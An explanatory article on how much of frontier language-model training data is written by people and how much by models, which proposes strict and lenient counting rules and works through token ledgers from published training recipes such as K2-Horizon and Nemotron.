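# How much of frontier AI training data is written by humans and how much is generated by models

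## How frontier models are trained and where their data comes from

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it writes by repeatedly adding a predicted piece to the passage. During training, developers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that its predictions fit a vast body of example text. The first large language models learned almost entirely from text written by people, such as web pages, books and source code. Since about 2023, developers have added more and more text written by other models. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, now learn from both.

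The laboratories behind the leading closed models don't publish how much of their training data is written by humans and how much is generated by models. Most of the detail therefore comes from open models, whose makers release the training data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, does the same for a larger family.

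### Tokens, and prediction as imitation

Before training a language model, developers build a tokenizer, a small program that cuts text into the tokens the model works on. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The larger *K2-Horizon* models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The smallest has about 64,000, so it uses more tokens for the same text. A trillion tokens of training data is therefore not quite the same amount of text for every model.

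The basic training task is next-token prediction. The model receives the first part of a document and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make the penalty slightly smaller. This happens at every position in every document. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the idea back to the mathematicians Andrei Markov and Claude Shannon, and describes the aim as training a model "to output human-like text".

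Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce what a demonstrator did, with no reward for good results. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

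The mathematics also settles what the model imitates. Suppose that documents come from some source q, and that the model assigns them probabilities p. The average penalty per document is then

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q), the entropy of the source, measures how unpredictable the source is in itself, and KL(q‖p), the divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the source's. Training can only reduce the second term, and that term reaches zero only when p equals q. Nothing in the formula refers to people. If people wrote the documents, the model moves towards human writing; if another model wrote them, it moves towards that model, habits included. The K2 Team met a comic case of this when it had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write programming exercises: 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The team cut the phrase out. Had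 it stayed, it would have been one more regularity for the new model to learn.

### Who writes the tokens at each stage

Developers train a frontier model in stages, each starting from the parameters produced by the one before. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very broad collection of text and gains most of its knowledge. Olmo 3 pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web pages and similar sources, with a large new collection of academic PDFs that the developers converted to plain text. People wrote most of this kind of text without knowing that a model would train on it. But some developers now also use model-written text, and *K2-Horizon* drew on roughly 10 trillion tokens of it in pretraining alone.

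Mid-training comes next. Developers train the model in the same way but on a much narrower selection of data, with more weight on mathematics, code and long documents. The term is recent and has no agreed definition; it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for this stage. The K2 flagship used 1.9 trillion, during which its developers also increased the length of text it can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The data combines selected human-written documents with worked solutions and records of software agents at work. Models wrote much of the material in those solutions and records.

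Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations that pair a request with a good answer. Like pretraining, this is imitation, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the two together for that reason. Developers of the early chat assistants paid annotators to write the answers, but stronger models now write many of them. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on synthetic examples with long step-by-step thinking, and the K2 Team used two models from Chinese laboratories, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to produce both tasks and solutions.

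In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes every token that it learns from. It receives a task and makes an attempt, called a rollout. A verifier, such as a set of software tests, scores the attempt, and the training program raises the probability of attempts that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. In the simplest version, the program adjusts the parameters as it would in next-token prediction, but multiplies the adjustment by how far the score was above or below average. People may have written the task or the tests. They may also supply the score by comparing two answers and picking the better one, and a second model can learn to predict their choices.

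The stages do not always follow this order, and their data can overlap. The K2 flagship had its last round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to fill gaps that the earlier steps had left. Its developers also took tens of millions of assistant conversations, most of them with answers by GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote them as plain text and added them to the pretraining data. Pierre-Carl Langlais argues in Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining* (2026) that there is no longer a clear line between the stages. The stages still differ a good deal in objective and size, so this may be too strong, but the name of a stage is now a poor guide to who wrote its data.

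Closed laboratories say they use the same kinds of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public web data, material from partner organisations, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, work that experienced professionals produced for training, and synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The text comes to more than 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Anthropic also employs crowd workers to choose between answers and to do safety testing. Neither document gives the proportion of data that comes from each source.

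### The main kinds of model-generated data

"Synthetic data" is a wide label, and the things under it stand at very different distances from human writing.

Rephrased web pages are the synthetic data closest to human writing. A developer takes an existing document, the seed, and has a model, the generator, reword or reformat it. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by a research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA, gives a small example. The seed is a sentence about California's electricity in 2019, when the state generated about 285 TWh, nearly a fifth of it solar. The rewritten version gives these figures as "285 terawatt-hours" and "close to 20%". It keeps every fact but changes almost every phrase. Because the generator only has to reformat text, a small, cheap model is enough, and developers can process trillions of tokens of web text.

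A generator can also write a textbook without a source page. The developer supplies a topic and possibly an audience, and the generator writes a chapter from what it absorbed in its own training, such as a beginner's introduction to sorting algorithms with exercises at the end. Microsoft made the method known in 2023 with its phi models. One of these, phi-1.5, was a small model trained on a dataset of about 30 billion tokens, largely of this sort, and it matched models ten times its size on tests of common-sense reasoning. Microsoft nonetheless went back to mixing in web text for the next version. Tramel plausibly explains that nobody can list everything a model should know, whereas the web already covers most of it. The K2 Team combined generated text with web sources. For each of some 6 million questions, it retrieved eight documents from its own web collection and had a generator use them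 to write a new text in a set form, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum.

Other synthetic data supplies reasoning that people seldom write down. Mathematicians publish proofs but usually leave out their false starts and second thoughts. Reasoning models write out such working at length, and a developer can train a new model on it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The K2 Team gave about 250 million mathematics problems to two existing models and combined each problem with the resulting reasoning and answer, which produced about 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The team did not check the answers, arguing that a model learns from each token separately, so a line containing "2 + 2 = 5" teaches it one wrong thing among many correct ones. A program generated over 80% of the problems by filling in templates, so for much of this material no person wrote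 the question either.

Reinforcement learning rollouts look similar, but the model being trained writes them. For example, a model fixing a bug might open some files, guess at the cause, change a few lines and run the tests. When they fail, it tries something else, and they pass. The rollout is the record of all this, and the passing tests make it worth learning from. No person needs to have written a solution for the model to copy. Developers can also save successful rollouts and later use them as demonstrations for a different model, which makes them distillation data.

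Self-play relies least on human text. Two copies of a system play a game against each other, the rules determine the winner, and the system learns from the result. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017, learned the board game Go this way, starting from random moves and using no human games. The K2 Team also generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues in which one copy of GPT-OSS-120B attempted a problem while another, which had the reference answer, asked it probing questions. This was distillation rather than self-play, because the dialogues were used to train a third model and neither copy learned from the outcome.

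### Why anyone wants the number

The human share of training data matters partly because the supply of human text is limited. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining in its familiar form would end because "we have but one internet", and researchers have tried to estimate when human text will run short. Reusing the same text helps only up to a point. Tramel puts the useful limit at about four passes through the data, and nearer two for the sparse architectures that most large models now use. If little more human text is available, further growth has to come from generated text, and the human share shows how far that change has gone.

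People expect language models to use human concepts, reason in language that a reader can follow and make recognisable mistakes. These expectations, and some arguments about AI safety, depend on the fact that models learned by imitating people. A model that learned mostly from other models' text, or from its own scored attempts, might still meet these expectations, but somebody would have to show that it does, because it didn't learn mainly by imitating people.

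The human share of training data is hard to measure, even with access to the data, and closed laboratories do not publish it. A page rephrased by a model, for example, has a person's facts in the model's words. In one part of the K2 collection, the developers appended questions to human-written web pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, and used an ordinary program to compute the answers. A single document there therefore mixes human writing with text that neither a person nor a language model composed. The share also depends on the unit of measurement, because a stage that is small in tokens may use a lot of computing power or have a large effect on the finished model.

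The other question is whether model-generated data is independent of human data. Much of K2-Horizon's training data was generated by GPT-OSS-120B, which was itself trained on human text. On one view, this output is second-hand human writing, so a falling human share means little. That view does not hold for all model-generated data, since AlphaGo Zero used no human input except the rules of the game. Most of the data language models are now trained on falls between these two cases, and how much of the human source remains in it is an empirical question.

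## Deciding which data counts as human-written

The developers of ELMOD, a small German-first language model, had 83.93 billion tokens of text that they considered poor in educational value. They used another model, Qwen3-8B, to rewrite each document in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, which produced 73.33 billion tokens, according to *From Data to Device* (2026). All of the rewritten text could count as human-written if the criterion is where the facts came from, but none of it would if the criterion is who wrote the words. People might also disagree about the quantity, because the rewriting removed about an eighth of the tokens.

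Calculating the human-written share of training data requires deciding how to classify cases like this one. People who disagree about them are often answering different questions, so it helps to ask separately who produced the tokens, where the content came from, and who or what selected the item for training.

### Three questions about every item

The producer of a text is the source of its exact words, which may be a person, a language model or an ordinary program. A vision model that reads a scanned book outputs every token of the resulting text, but it would be odd to call it the writer. A workable test is whether the task left any choice of words. Two accurate transcriptions of a page are identical, so the book's author still counts as the producer of the transcribed text. A model that translates the page counts as the producer of the translation, because accurate translations usually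 differ. The test is imperfect, since a vision model may guess at a smudged line, and it then counts as the producer of those words.

Content means the facts, arguments and events in the text. A generator can take them from a document in its prompt or from what it learned in training. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes rephrasing from the "generator-driven" approach, in which a large model writes training text from scratch. But rephrased text does not always have a human source. In *K2-Horizon*, one model took mathematical reasoning that another model had written and rewrote it as study guides and dialogues, producing about 2 trillion tokens.

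Selection may be the work of a human rater, a model that scores documents, or a fixed rule. It leaves the words alone but can change a collection a great deal. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two datasets drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl, improved benchmark results through aggressive filtering by models, at the cost of removing 90% of the data, as Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, point out. Suppose that a document x has frequency q(x) before filtering, that the filter keeps it with probability k(x), and that the filter keeps a fraction K of all documents. Its frequency after filtering is

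q(x) · k(x) / K

If K is 0.1, a document that the filter always keeps becomes ten times as common, and one that it always rejects disappears. Where q(x) is zero, the result is also zero, so a filter, unlike a rewriting model, can't add a sentence that wasn't already there.

The selection of human-written pages still matters. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained small models on different datasets and compared their average benchmark scores. Models trained on web pages rated high for educational quality scored 11.82, and those trained on low-rated pages scored 8.83. A classifier based on a language model's judgements produced the ratings. The best human-written web dataset scored 13.77 and the best synthetic one 13.54, a much smaller gap than the one between high-rated and low-rated human pages. The models had only 1.2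 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, so the gaps may be different for frontier models.

Selection is therefore worth recording, but in its own column. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a partial precedent. It has separate fields for how the data was collected and how it was labelled, but both entries are "Hybrid", followed by a list that includes automated, manual and synthetic methods.

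### Coding the hard cases

There are two ways to count human-written tokens. Under a strict rule, a token is human-written only if a person chose it. A lenient rule also includes tokens that restate something a person wrote. Neither rule considers how the text was selected. If a document mixes sources, both rules apply to each part separately.

| Item | Who produced the tokens | Where the content came from | Who or what selected it | Human under strict rule | Human under lenient rule |
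|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text that a model-based quality filter kept | Person | Person | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Scanned book that a vision model transcribed | Person; the model copied | Person | Whoever chose the book | Yes | Yes |
| Web page that a model rephrased | Model | Human page | Often a model or fixed rule | No | Yes |
| Machine translation of a human text | Model | Human original | Varies | No | Yes |
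| Human draft that a chatbot polished | Person and model | Person | Often the author | Only the surviving words | Yes |
| Human question with a model's answer | Person, then model | Person, then generator | Varies | Question only | Question only |
| Model's answer that a human rater chose | Model | Generator | Person | No | No |
| Pull request with inserted "thoughts" | People for code, model for thoughts | Developers' work, then the model's inference | Mostly fixed rules | Code only | Code only |
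| Web page with computed answers | Person for page, program for questions and answers | Page, then calculations on it | Model for page, random draw for questions | Page only | Page only |

The polished draft is the hardest case in practice. A developer needs the original draft to see which words survived and apply the strict rule exactly, but a training set normally contains only the finished text. Treating the whole text as model-written gives a lower bound on the human share.

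In a question-and-answer document, most of the tokens usually belong to the answer. In one set of K2 instruction data, the median reasoning trace was 3,600 tokens long and the median response was 465. Even a fairly long question written by a person could be a small part of such a document, so counting the whole document as human-written would be hard to defend.

An answer does not count as human-written just because a rater chose it. A rater who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. If the chosen answer counted as human-written, a single click would count the same as writing several hundred words. Thousands of such choices can still shape a model's behaviour, so they are recorded in the selection column.

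### Real code with invented thoughts

Two datasets from *K2-Horizon* are good tests of the scheme because the developers documented exactly which parts came from where.

For the first set, the team collected about 21 million pull requests dating from 2020 to 2024 from the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, together with its description and discussion. It shows what a developer changed but seldom records the reasoning behind each step, so the team gave the files, changes and discussion to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and asked it to write a description of the task, the developer's reasoning before each change, and a closing summary. A program then placed this prose around the original files and edits. The finished documents look like the record of an agent working on the code, but "only the thoughts are synthetic". The set has 14.6 million documents,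 which contain 181 billion tokens of code and prose.

A model wrote the prose in these documents and people apparently wrote the code, but the human share of each document also depends on its layout. The program varied the layout at random, so some documents show whole files, others show only the changed lines, and some repeat the changed files at the end. The proportion of human tokens therefore differs between versions, even though the developer and the model wrote the same things in each. Some of the code may also have come from coding assistants, which many developers started using during those years.

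Even under the lenient rule, the thoughts don't count as human-written. Nobody had written down what the developer was thinking, so the model had no human account to restate. It had to infer a line of reasoning from the result, and the developer's actual reasoning may have been quite different. The closing summary is closer to a restatement of the change, so someone applying the lenient rule could reasonably count it as human-written.

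### Answers that nobody wrote

The other K2 dataset contains the web pages with computed answers. The team used pages of over 300 words from its top quality tier and paired each with one to five questions from 11 templates. Besides letter counts, the templates' topics include words that appear exactly three times, the most frequent verbs and the places mentioned most. The program used spaCy, a language-analysis tool, to find verbs and names.

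One of the answers is "The letter 'g' occurs 28 times in the text." A member of the team presumably wrote the template for this sentence once, and the program then filled in the letter and the number on page after page. These sentences need a separate category, program-generated text, because no person wrote each one and no language model generated them. The many K2 mathematics problems that a program made from templates belong in the same category. Subtracting the model-generated share from 100% therefore overstates the human share, because the remainder includes program-generated text.

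An answer that gives the number of times the letter "g" occurs in a page on gardening states a new fact about the page. It does not restate what the page's author wrote, because the author was not telling anyone that number. A very lenient coder might still classify the answers as human content, based on the K2 Team's argument that they contain only information already in the page.

### One corpus, two shares

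An invented pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens shows how much depends on the rule. Its proportions are made up.

| Material | Billion tokens | Human, strict | Human, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages, after a model-based filter | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Transcribed books | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rephrased web pages | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Machine translations of human articles | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pull requests (7 code, 3 thoughts) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
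| Filtered web pages with computed answers (4 page, 1 questions and answers) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Human questions with model answers (1 question, 9 answer) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Textbooks that a model wrote from a topic list | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 82 |

The same text is 57% human-written under the strict rule and 82% under the lenient rule. The difference comes entirely from the rephrased pages and the translations. If the strict rule also excluded text selected by a model-based filter, the original web pages would drop out and the human share would fall to 13%. That figure would be misleading, because people wrote those pages.

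Two analysts could honestly report opposite trends if one used the strict definition and the other the lenient one. Suppose the developer rephrases the same web pages again in another style, adding another 20 billion tokens. The strict share falls from 57% to 47.5%, because the corpus is larger but contains no more human wording. The lenient share rises from 82% to 85%, although nobody has written anything new.

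A developer should therefore report a range, here 57–82% of pretraining tokens as human-written, and give the amount of rephrased and translated text separately so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question. Program-generated text should also be listed separately, even if it is only 1%, as in this example.

### Which rule is better?

The case for the lenient rule is that rephrasing mostly passes on information that people supplied. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares high-quality rephrasing to aggressive filtering, because the aim is to make better use of information already in the web page. The ELMOD results fit this view, since models trained only on rephrased low-quality text did about as well as models trained on better original text. Niklaus and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an experiment in which generators of different sizes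 turned web pages into mathematics problems. Training on the output of a 1-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 15.31, against 14.76 for a 27-billion-parameter generator. If the generators had been adding a lot of information that wasn't in the pages, the larger one should have had an advantage. The result therefore suggests that much of the useful content came from the pages.

However, "rephrasing" is a loose term. The same experiments also used prompts to continue the text or to write a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. A page about a bakery might become a problem about the price of forty loaves that the page never mentioned. Anyone making a lenient count has to check the prompts as well as the name of the dataset.

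The strict rule avoids that difficulty because a developer knows whether a generator wrote a passage and doesn't have to judge how faithful it is to its source. The rule also fits the training objective better, since next-token prediction makes a model imitate whoever chose the tokens. ELMOD's developers thought that their rewriting had probably left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational material, which is part of how people write. The way text is rewritten also affects results. When Niklaus and colleagues kept the source pages and the generator fixed and changed only the prompt, scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31.

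The strict rule is the better default, especially for measuring how much a model has learned by imitating people. The lenient rule is more useful for measuring how much a model still depends on human sources of information.

### Where published definitions draw the line

Published labels often come close to the strict rule, but not always. Niklaus and colleagues class filtered web text as non-synthetic and rephrased web text as synthetic, although both involve a model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* likewise separates rating pages with a model from generating text with one. The data mixture in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, names the two kinds of web data differently, for example "crawl-high" and "syn-crawl-high".

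The same report labels legal data much less consistently. NVIDIA introduces its legal collection as a set of synthetic datasets, but the collection includes the Code of Federal Regulations, extracted from web files. NVIDIA labels 5.4 million case summaries "LLM-cleaned", although a model wrote them. The part of the collection that it specifically labels synthetic includes paragraphs from real court decisions that a model only sorted into categories. Another NVIDIA dataset, Nemotron-CC-Math, falls between transcription and rewriting. NVIDIA describes it as web data from a pipeline in which a language model helps to standardize the notation of equations and remove noise. Under the strict rule, most of it is probably human-written if the model left the surrounding prose unchanged.

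For legal disclosure, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) counts data as synthetic when a model is trained "directly on the outputs of another AI model". It excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as by adding a text description to an image, although the strict rule would count that description as model-generated. Rephrased web pages seem to fall within the definition, but a company could try to describe the rewriting as cleaning. It is unclear whether a model's own rollouts count, since they are not the outputs of *another* model. Companies report public synthetic datasets with other public datasets. The synthetic-data section of a completed form is therefore not a full list of the model-written material.

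A single report can classify the same data in two ways. The K2 Team says that about three quarters of the tokens it kept from NVIDIA's public web datasets are synthetic, because they are rephrasings, translations and generated question-answer pairs. But its breakdown of candidate training mixes lists the same material under "Web". Counting that whole category as human-written would overstate the human share.

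## Counting tokens in published training recipes

Once every source in a training run has a label for who wrote it, the human share is a weighted average. Each source counts in proportion to the number of its tokens that the model trained on:

human share = Σ (uᵢ · rᵢ · hᵢ) / Σ (uᵢ · rᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the number of unique tokens in source i, rᵢ is the number of passes the developer made through it, and hᵢ is the fraction of its tokens that people wrote, under either the strict or the lenient rule. The number of passes can be below 1 because developers often use only a sample of a large source.

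Multiplying the size of each source in a recipe by its number of passes gives the tokens it contributes to training. Adding these up for each class of author and dividing by the total gives that class's share. Program-generated text and text of unknown authorship should have their own classes. Each share should come with a list of the training stages it covers, because a figure for pretraining alone can differ a good deal from one that includes fine-tuning.

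Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of human-written pages and 300 billion tokens of synthetic text. People wrote 25% of this collection. If the developer makes three passes through the human pages and one through the synthetic text, the model trains on 300 billion tokens of each, and the human share of the training run is 50%.

Some developers publish the percentage of training tokens from each category, which makes the calculation easier because those percentages already include repeated passes over the same data. Most technical reports give some sizes and some percentages, which the analyst has to reconcile.

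### Text generated and text used

Developers often report how much synthetic text they generated, which can be far more than they used. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an extreme case. To improve the larger model's command of Indian languages, NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens, mostly by having a model translate English documents. The training stage that used this text had a budget of only 100 billion tokens, of which NVIDIA planned to use 10 billion for Indian-language text, some of it human-written. Under that plan, less than 0.4% of the generated tokens could have reached the model in that stage.

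Repeated passes cause the opposite error, because a source can supply more training tokens than it contains. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The developers made three passes through their raw source code, which supplied about 958 billion training tokens, so the code itself must contain roughly 320 billion. Counting only the smaller number would miss two thirds of the training tokens that came from human-written code. The developers repeated no dataset more than four times, because they found no gains beyond that point.

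*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean telephone company SK Telecom, gives only unique tokens for its web sources, counting each dataset once however often the developers used it. The developers used 3.68 trillion unique tokens of English web text in the first stage of pretraining and 0.22 trillion in the second. These numbers are useful for judging how much text was available, but they give the share of training only if the developers did not repeat any data.

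Unique tokens may also repeat the same content. The mathematical part of *K2-Horizon* contains two models' solutions to the same problems, and study guides and dialogues based on one set of solutions, so a single problem could appear in four versions. The formula correctly counts all four as model-written text, but 3.3 trillion such tokens are much less varied than the same number from unrelated documents.

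### Token counts depend on the tokenizer

Motif Technologies trained the model in *Motif 3* (2026) on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The company estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it tested. A developer that reports 15 trillion tokens may therefore have used about the same amount of text.

The choice of tokenizer also affects the percentage of tokens that are human-written, unless the human and synthetic parts contain the same kind of text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trinity tokenizer averaged 4.84 bytes per token for English web text and 3.98 for French, while the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen 3 averaged 4.64 and 3.34. At these rates, a corpus with equal amounts, in bytes, of human-written French and model-written English would have a human share of 55% with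 the Trinity tokenizer and 58% with the Qwen tokenizer.

Bytes per token also vary with the type of text, even within one language. The Trinity tokenizer averages only 3.67 bytes per token on reasoning text, probably because such text contains more symbols and numbers. In a corpus split evenly by tokens between reasoning traces and English web pages, the traces make up only 43% of the bytes. Models write most of the reasoning text, so the synthetic share is somewhat larger when counted in tokens than in bytes.

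These differences are small compared with the others in this section. An analyst should convert all sources to one tokenizer where possible, and otherwise avoid drawing strong conclusions from a gap of two or three points.

### Tokens that the model reads but does not learn to predict

In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly exclude the prompt from the training loss, so the model receives the question as input but learns to predict only the answer. If a person wrote a 200-token question and a model wrote the 1,800-token answer, a person wrote 10% of the tokens in the document but none of the tokens the new model learns to predict.

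The human share of fine-tuning data can depend heavily on whether the count includes all tokens or only those in the training loss. The simulated tutoring sessions in *K2-Horizon* contain about 38 billion tokens, of which 27 billion are the student's reasoning and answers. A model wrote all of the text, but if human tutors had written the teacher's lines, the human share would have been about 28% of all tokens and zero of those in the loss. A count of fine-tuning data should therefore state which tokens it includes.

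Distillation also complicates the count, because a model can train on human-written text while learning mostly from another model's predictions. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained Lightning, the smaller of the two models, for 1 trillion tokens on the predictions of a larger model. At each position, the larger model supplied its 128 most probable next tokens with their probabilities. Matching those probabilities accounted for 90% of the training loss, and predicting the actual next token accounted for the other 10%. If the text was a human-written page, a token count would classify it as human, even though Lightning mostly learned to reproduce the larger model's predictions about it. Tokens used this way should be counted separately, since both "human" and "synthetic" would be misleading.

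### Synthetic text inside public datasets

Developers who did not generate any text with models may still train on a lot of model-written text, because popular public datasets contain it. The later versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC are the most important example.

The K2 Team reports using 1.2 trillion tokens from two partitions of filtered pages in version 2, along with 1.26 trillion from a synthetic partition and 0.69 trillion of generated questions and answers. From version 2.1, it kept about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 2.1 trillion came from a single synthetic partition. After the team discarded the lower-quality parts, at least 85% of the remaining web data from version 2.1 was therefore written by models.

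Labeling such a dataset only as "web" leaves trillions of model-written tokens unidentified. The label also doesn't distinguish model-written pages that crawlers collected from the open web, which even the dataset's publisher may not be able to identify.

### The K2-Horizon ledger

*K2-Horizon* is the best candidate for a full calculation because the team documented every large part of the corpus. Four of its six models trained on 21.92 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and the team says about 10 trillion of these were synthetic. That is roughly 45%, which seems to leave 55% written by people.

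The answer depends on where the synthetic text in public datasets went. The table below compares the published sizes of the datasets with an estimate of how much of each category the four models were trained on. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Category | Text available | Model-written part | Used in pretraining (estimate) | Passes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7.67 | 4.23 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
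| Source code | 3.03 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Code reasoning | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Instruction data | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Texts written from retrieved documents | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Languages other than English | 1.86 | Some | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 21.68 | At least 14.05 | 21.9 | 1.0 |

The estimates of use start from a candidate mixture that was 36.8% web text and 13.4% code by token count. The team chose this candidate because they predicted it would give the best results for large models, then moved about four percentage points from web text to mathematics and multilingual text. The table gives two points to each, an assumption consistent with the team's statement that multilingual text made up roughly 7% of the final mixture.

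In the table, the web category contains the top two quality tiers of the team's own collection, the parts of Nemotron-CC that the team kept and a small set of mathematical web pages. The table counts three quarters of the Nemotron-CC text as synthetic, following the team's estimate, and all instruction data as synthetic, although people wrote some of the questions. The code reasoning row leaves out an earlier version with 82 million documents, for which the team gives no token count, so the true number of passes over the code reasoning data was probably closer to one.

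The available text adds up to 21.7 trillion tokens, almost exactly the amount that the models trained on, and the developers would not have needed to repeat any category many times to reach its estimated use. Some of this agreement may be luck, but the simplest explanation is that the developers trained about once on nearly all the text they had.

Four categories consist almost entirely of model-written text: mathematical reasoning, code reasoning, instruction data and texts written from retrieved documents. They account for about 10.2 trillion of the tokens used, which already matches the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the team's description. That figure therefore very likely leaves out the rephrased pages in the web category and the synthetic part of the source code. The team does not confirm this, but it says that its own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens, which also suggests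 that the figure excludes text that NVIDIA had generated.

If the models saw the web datasets in proportion to their size, the web category adds about 4 trillion model-written tokens and source code another 0.7 trillion, bringing the synthetic total to about 15 trillion tokens, or 68% of the corpus. Using the available text instead of the estimated mixture gives 65%. Under the strict rule, people wrote about a third of the pretraining tokens rather than 55%. That share would be slightly lower if it excluded the translated questions and answers in the multilingual data.

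The result depends most on the web category. If the team had made two passes through the human-written pages in that category, it could have nearly filled it without synthetic text, and the human share would be close to 50%. Nothing suggests that it did, but a full list of passes per dataset would show for certain.

Under the lenient rule, the rephrased and translated web text also counts as human, which raises the human share to about 50%. Including the texts written from retrieved documents would raise it to about two thirds, but these are harder to classify. The generator had to draw on web pages to write them, but they include legal memoranda, project plans and game theory exercises, and much of the argument in such texts probably came from the generator.

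The K2 Team also says that nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked problems with explicit reasoning. This is about 3.7 trillion tokens. The 45% already includes them, because models wrote the reasoning and it falls within the four synthetic categories. Much of the remaining mathematics and code data consists of rewritten solutions or answers without the reasoning.

#### The largest model

The 375-billion-parameter flagship was trained on less text, with 7.05 trillion tokens in a first phase and 8.05 trillion in a second, for a total of 15.10 trillion. Its training began before all of the synthetic data was ready. For the second phase, the team raised the proportion of web text and replaced some source code with code reasoning to make the overall mixture match that of the other four models.

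If it did match, the flagship saw about 7 trillion tokens from the four synthetic categories and about 10 trillion model-written tokens in total. Dividing the advertised 10 trillion by 15.10 trillion gives a similar result only by coincidence, because the advertised figure describes the larger corpus.

#### After pretraining

Mid-training used only about 1.9 trillion tokens for each of the five larger models, so its effect on the total is limited even without a breakdown of human-written and model-written text. For the models with the 22-trillion-token corpus, the synthetic share of pretraining and mid-training together would be 63% if people had written all of the mid-training text and 71% if models had. The true share is probably closer to 71%, because the team had reserved 543 billion tokens of long, model-written code solutions for this stage.

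Supervised fine-tuning added 330 billion tokens for the flagship, less than 2% of its training tokens up to that point. A token count therefore mostly describes pretraining and gives very little information about the later stages. It is an even poorer measure of reinforcement learning, because much of the compute there goes into generating attempts.

### Other published recipes

No other recent developer gives enough detail for a ledger as complete as the one above. The table below includes two earlier datasets and Olmo 3 for comparison. Entries in the last column cover pretraining only and are derived, except those marked as having no basis for an estimate.

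| Year | Model or dataset | Tokens | What the developers disclose | Synthetic share (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dataset for phi-1.5 | About 30 billion | Largely generated textbooks | More than half |
| 2024 | First version of Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion synthetic | 30%, with one pass through everything |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 | Up to 5.9 trillion | Largely crawled web pages and similar sources | No basis for an exact estimate |
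| 2026 | Trinity Large, by Sirovatka and colleagues | 17 trillion, from a 20-trillion-token mixture | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated | About 40%, if all of them entered the mixture once |
| 2026 | Mellum 2, by Kojic and colleagues | 10.65 trillion | Synthetic web and code datasets, with no total | No basis for an estimate |
| 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic crawl text combined: 49% of the first phase, 38% of the second | At most 46% from synthetic crawl text; other synthetic data comes on top |
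| 2026 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 8.2 trillion | 3.9 trillion unique tokens of English web text, mainly from Nemotron-CC 2.1 | Up to 48% from this source, with one pass; other synthetic data comes on top |
| 2026 | *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets | About half, if the parts have the same proportions as in K2-Horizon |
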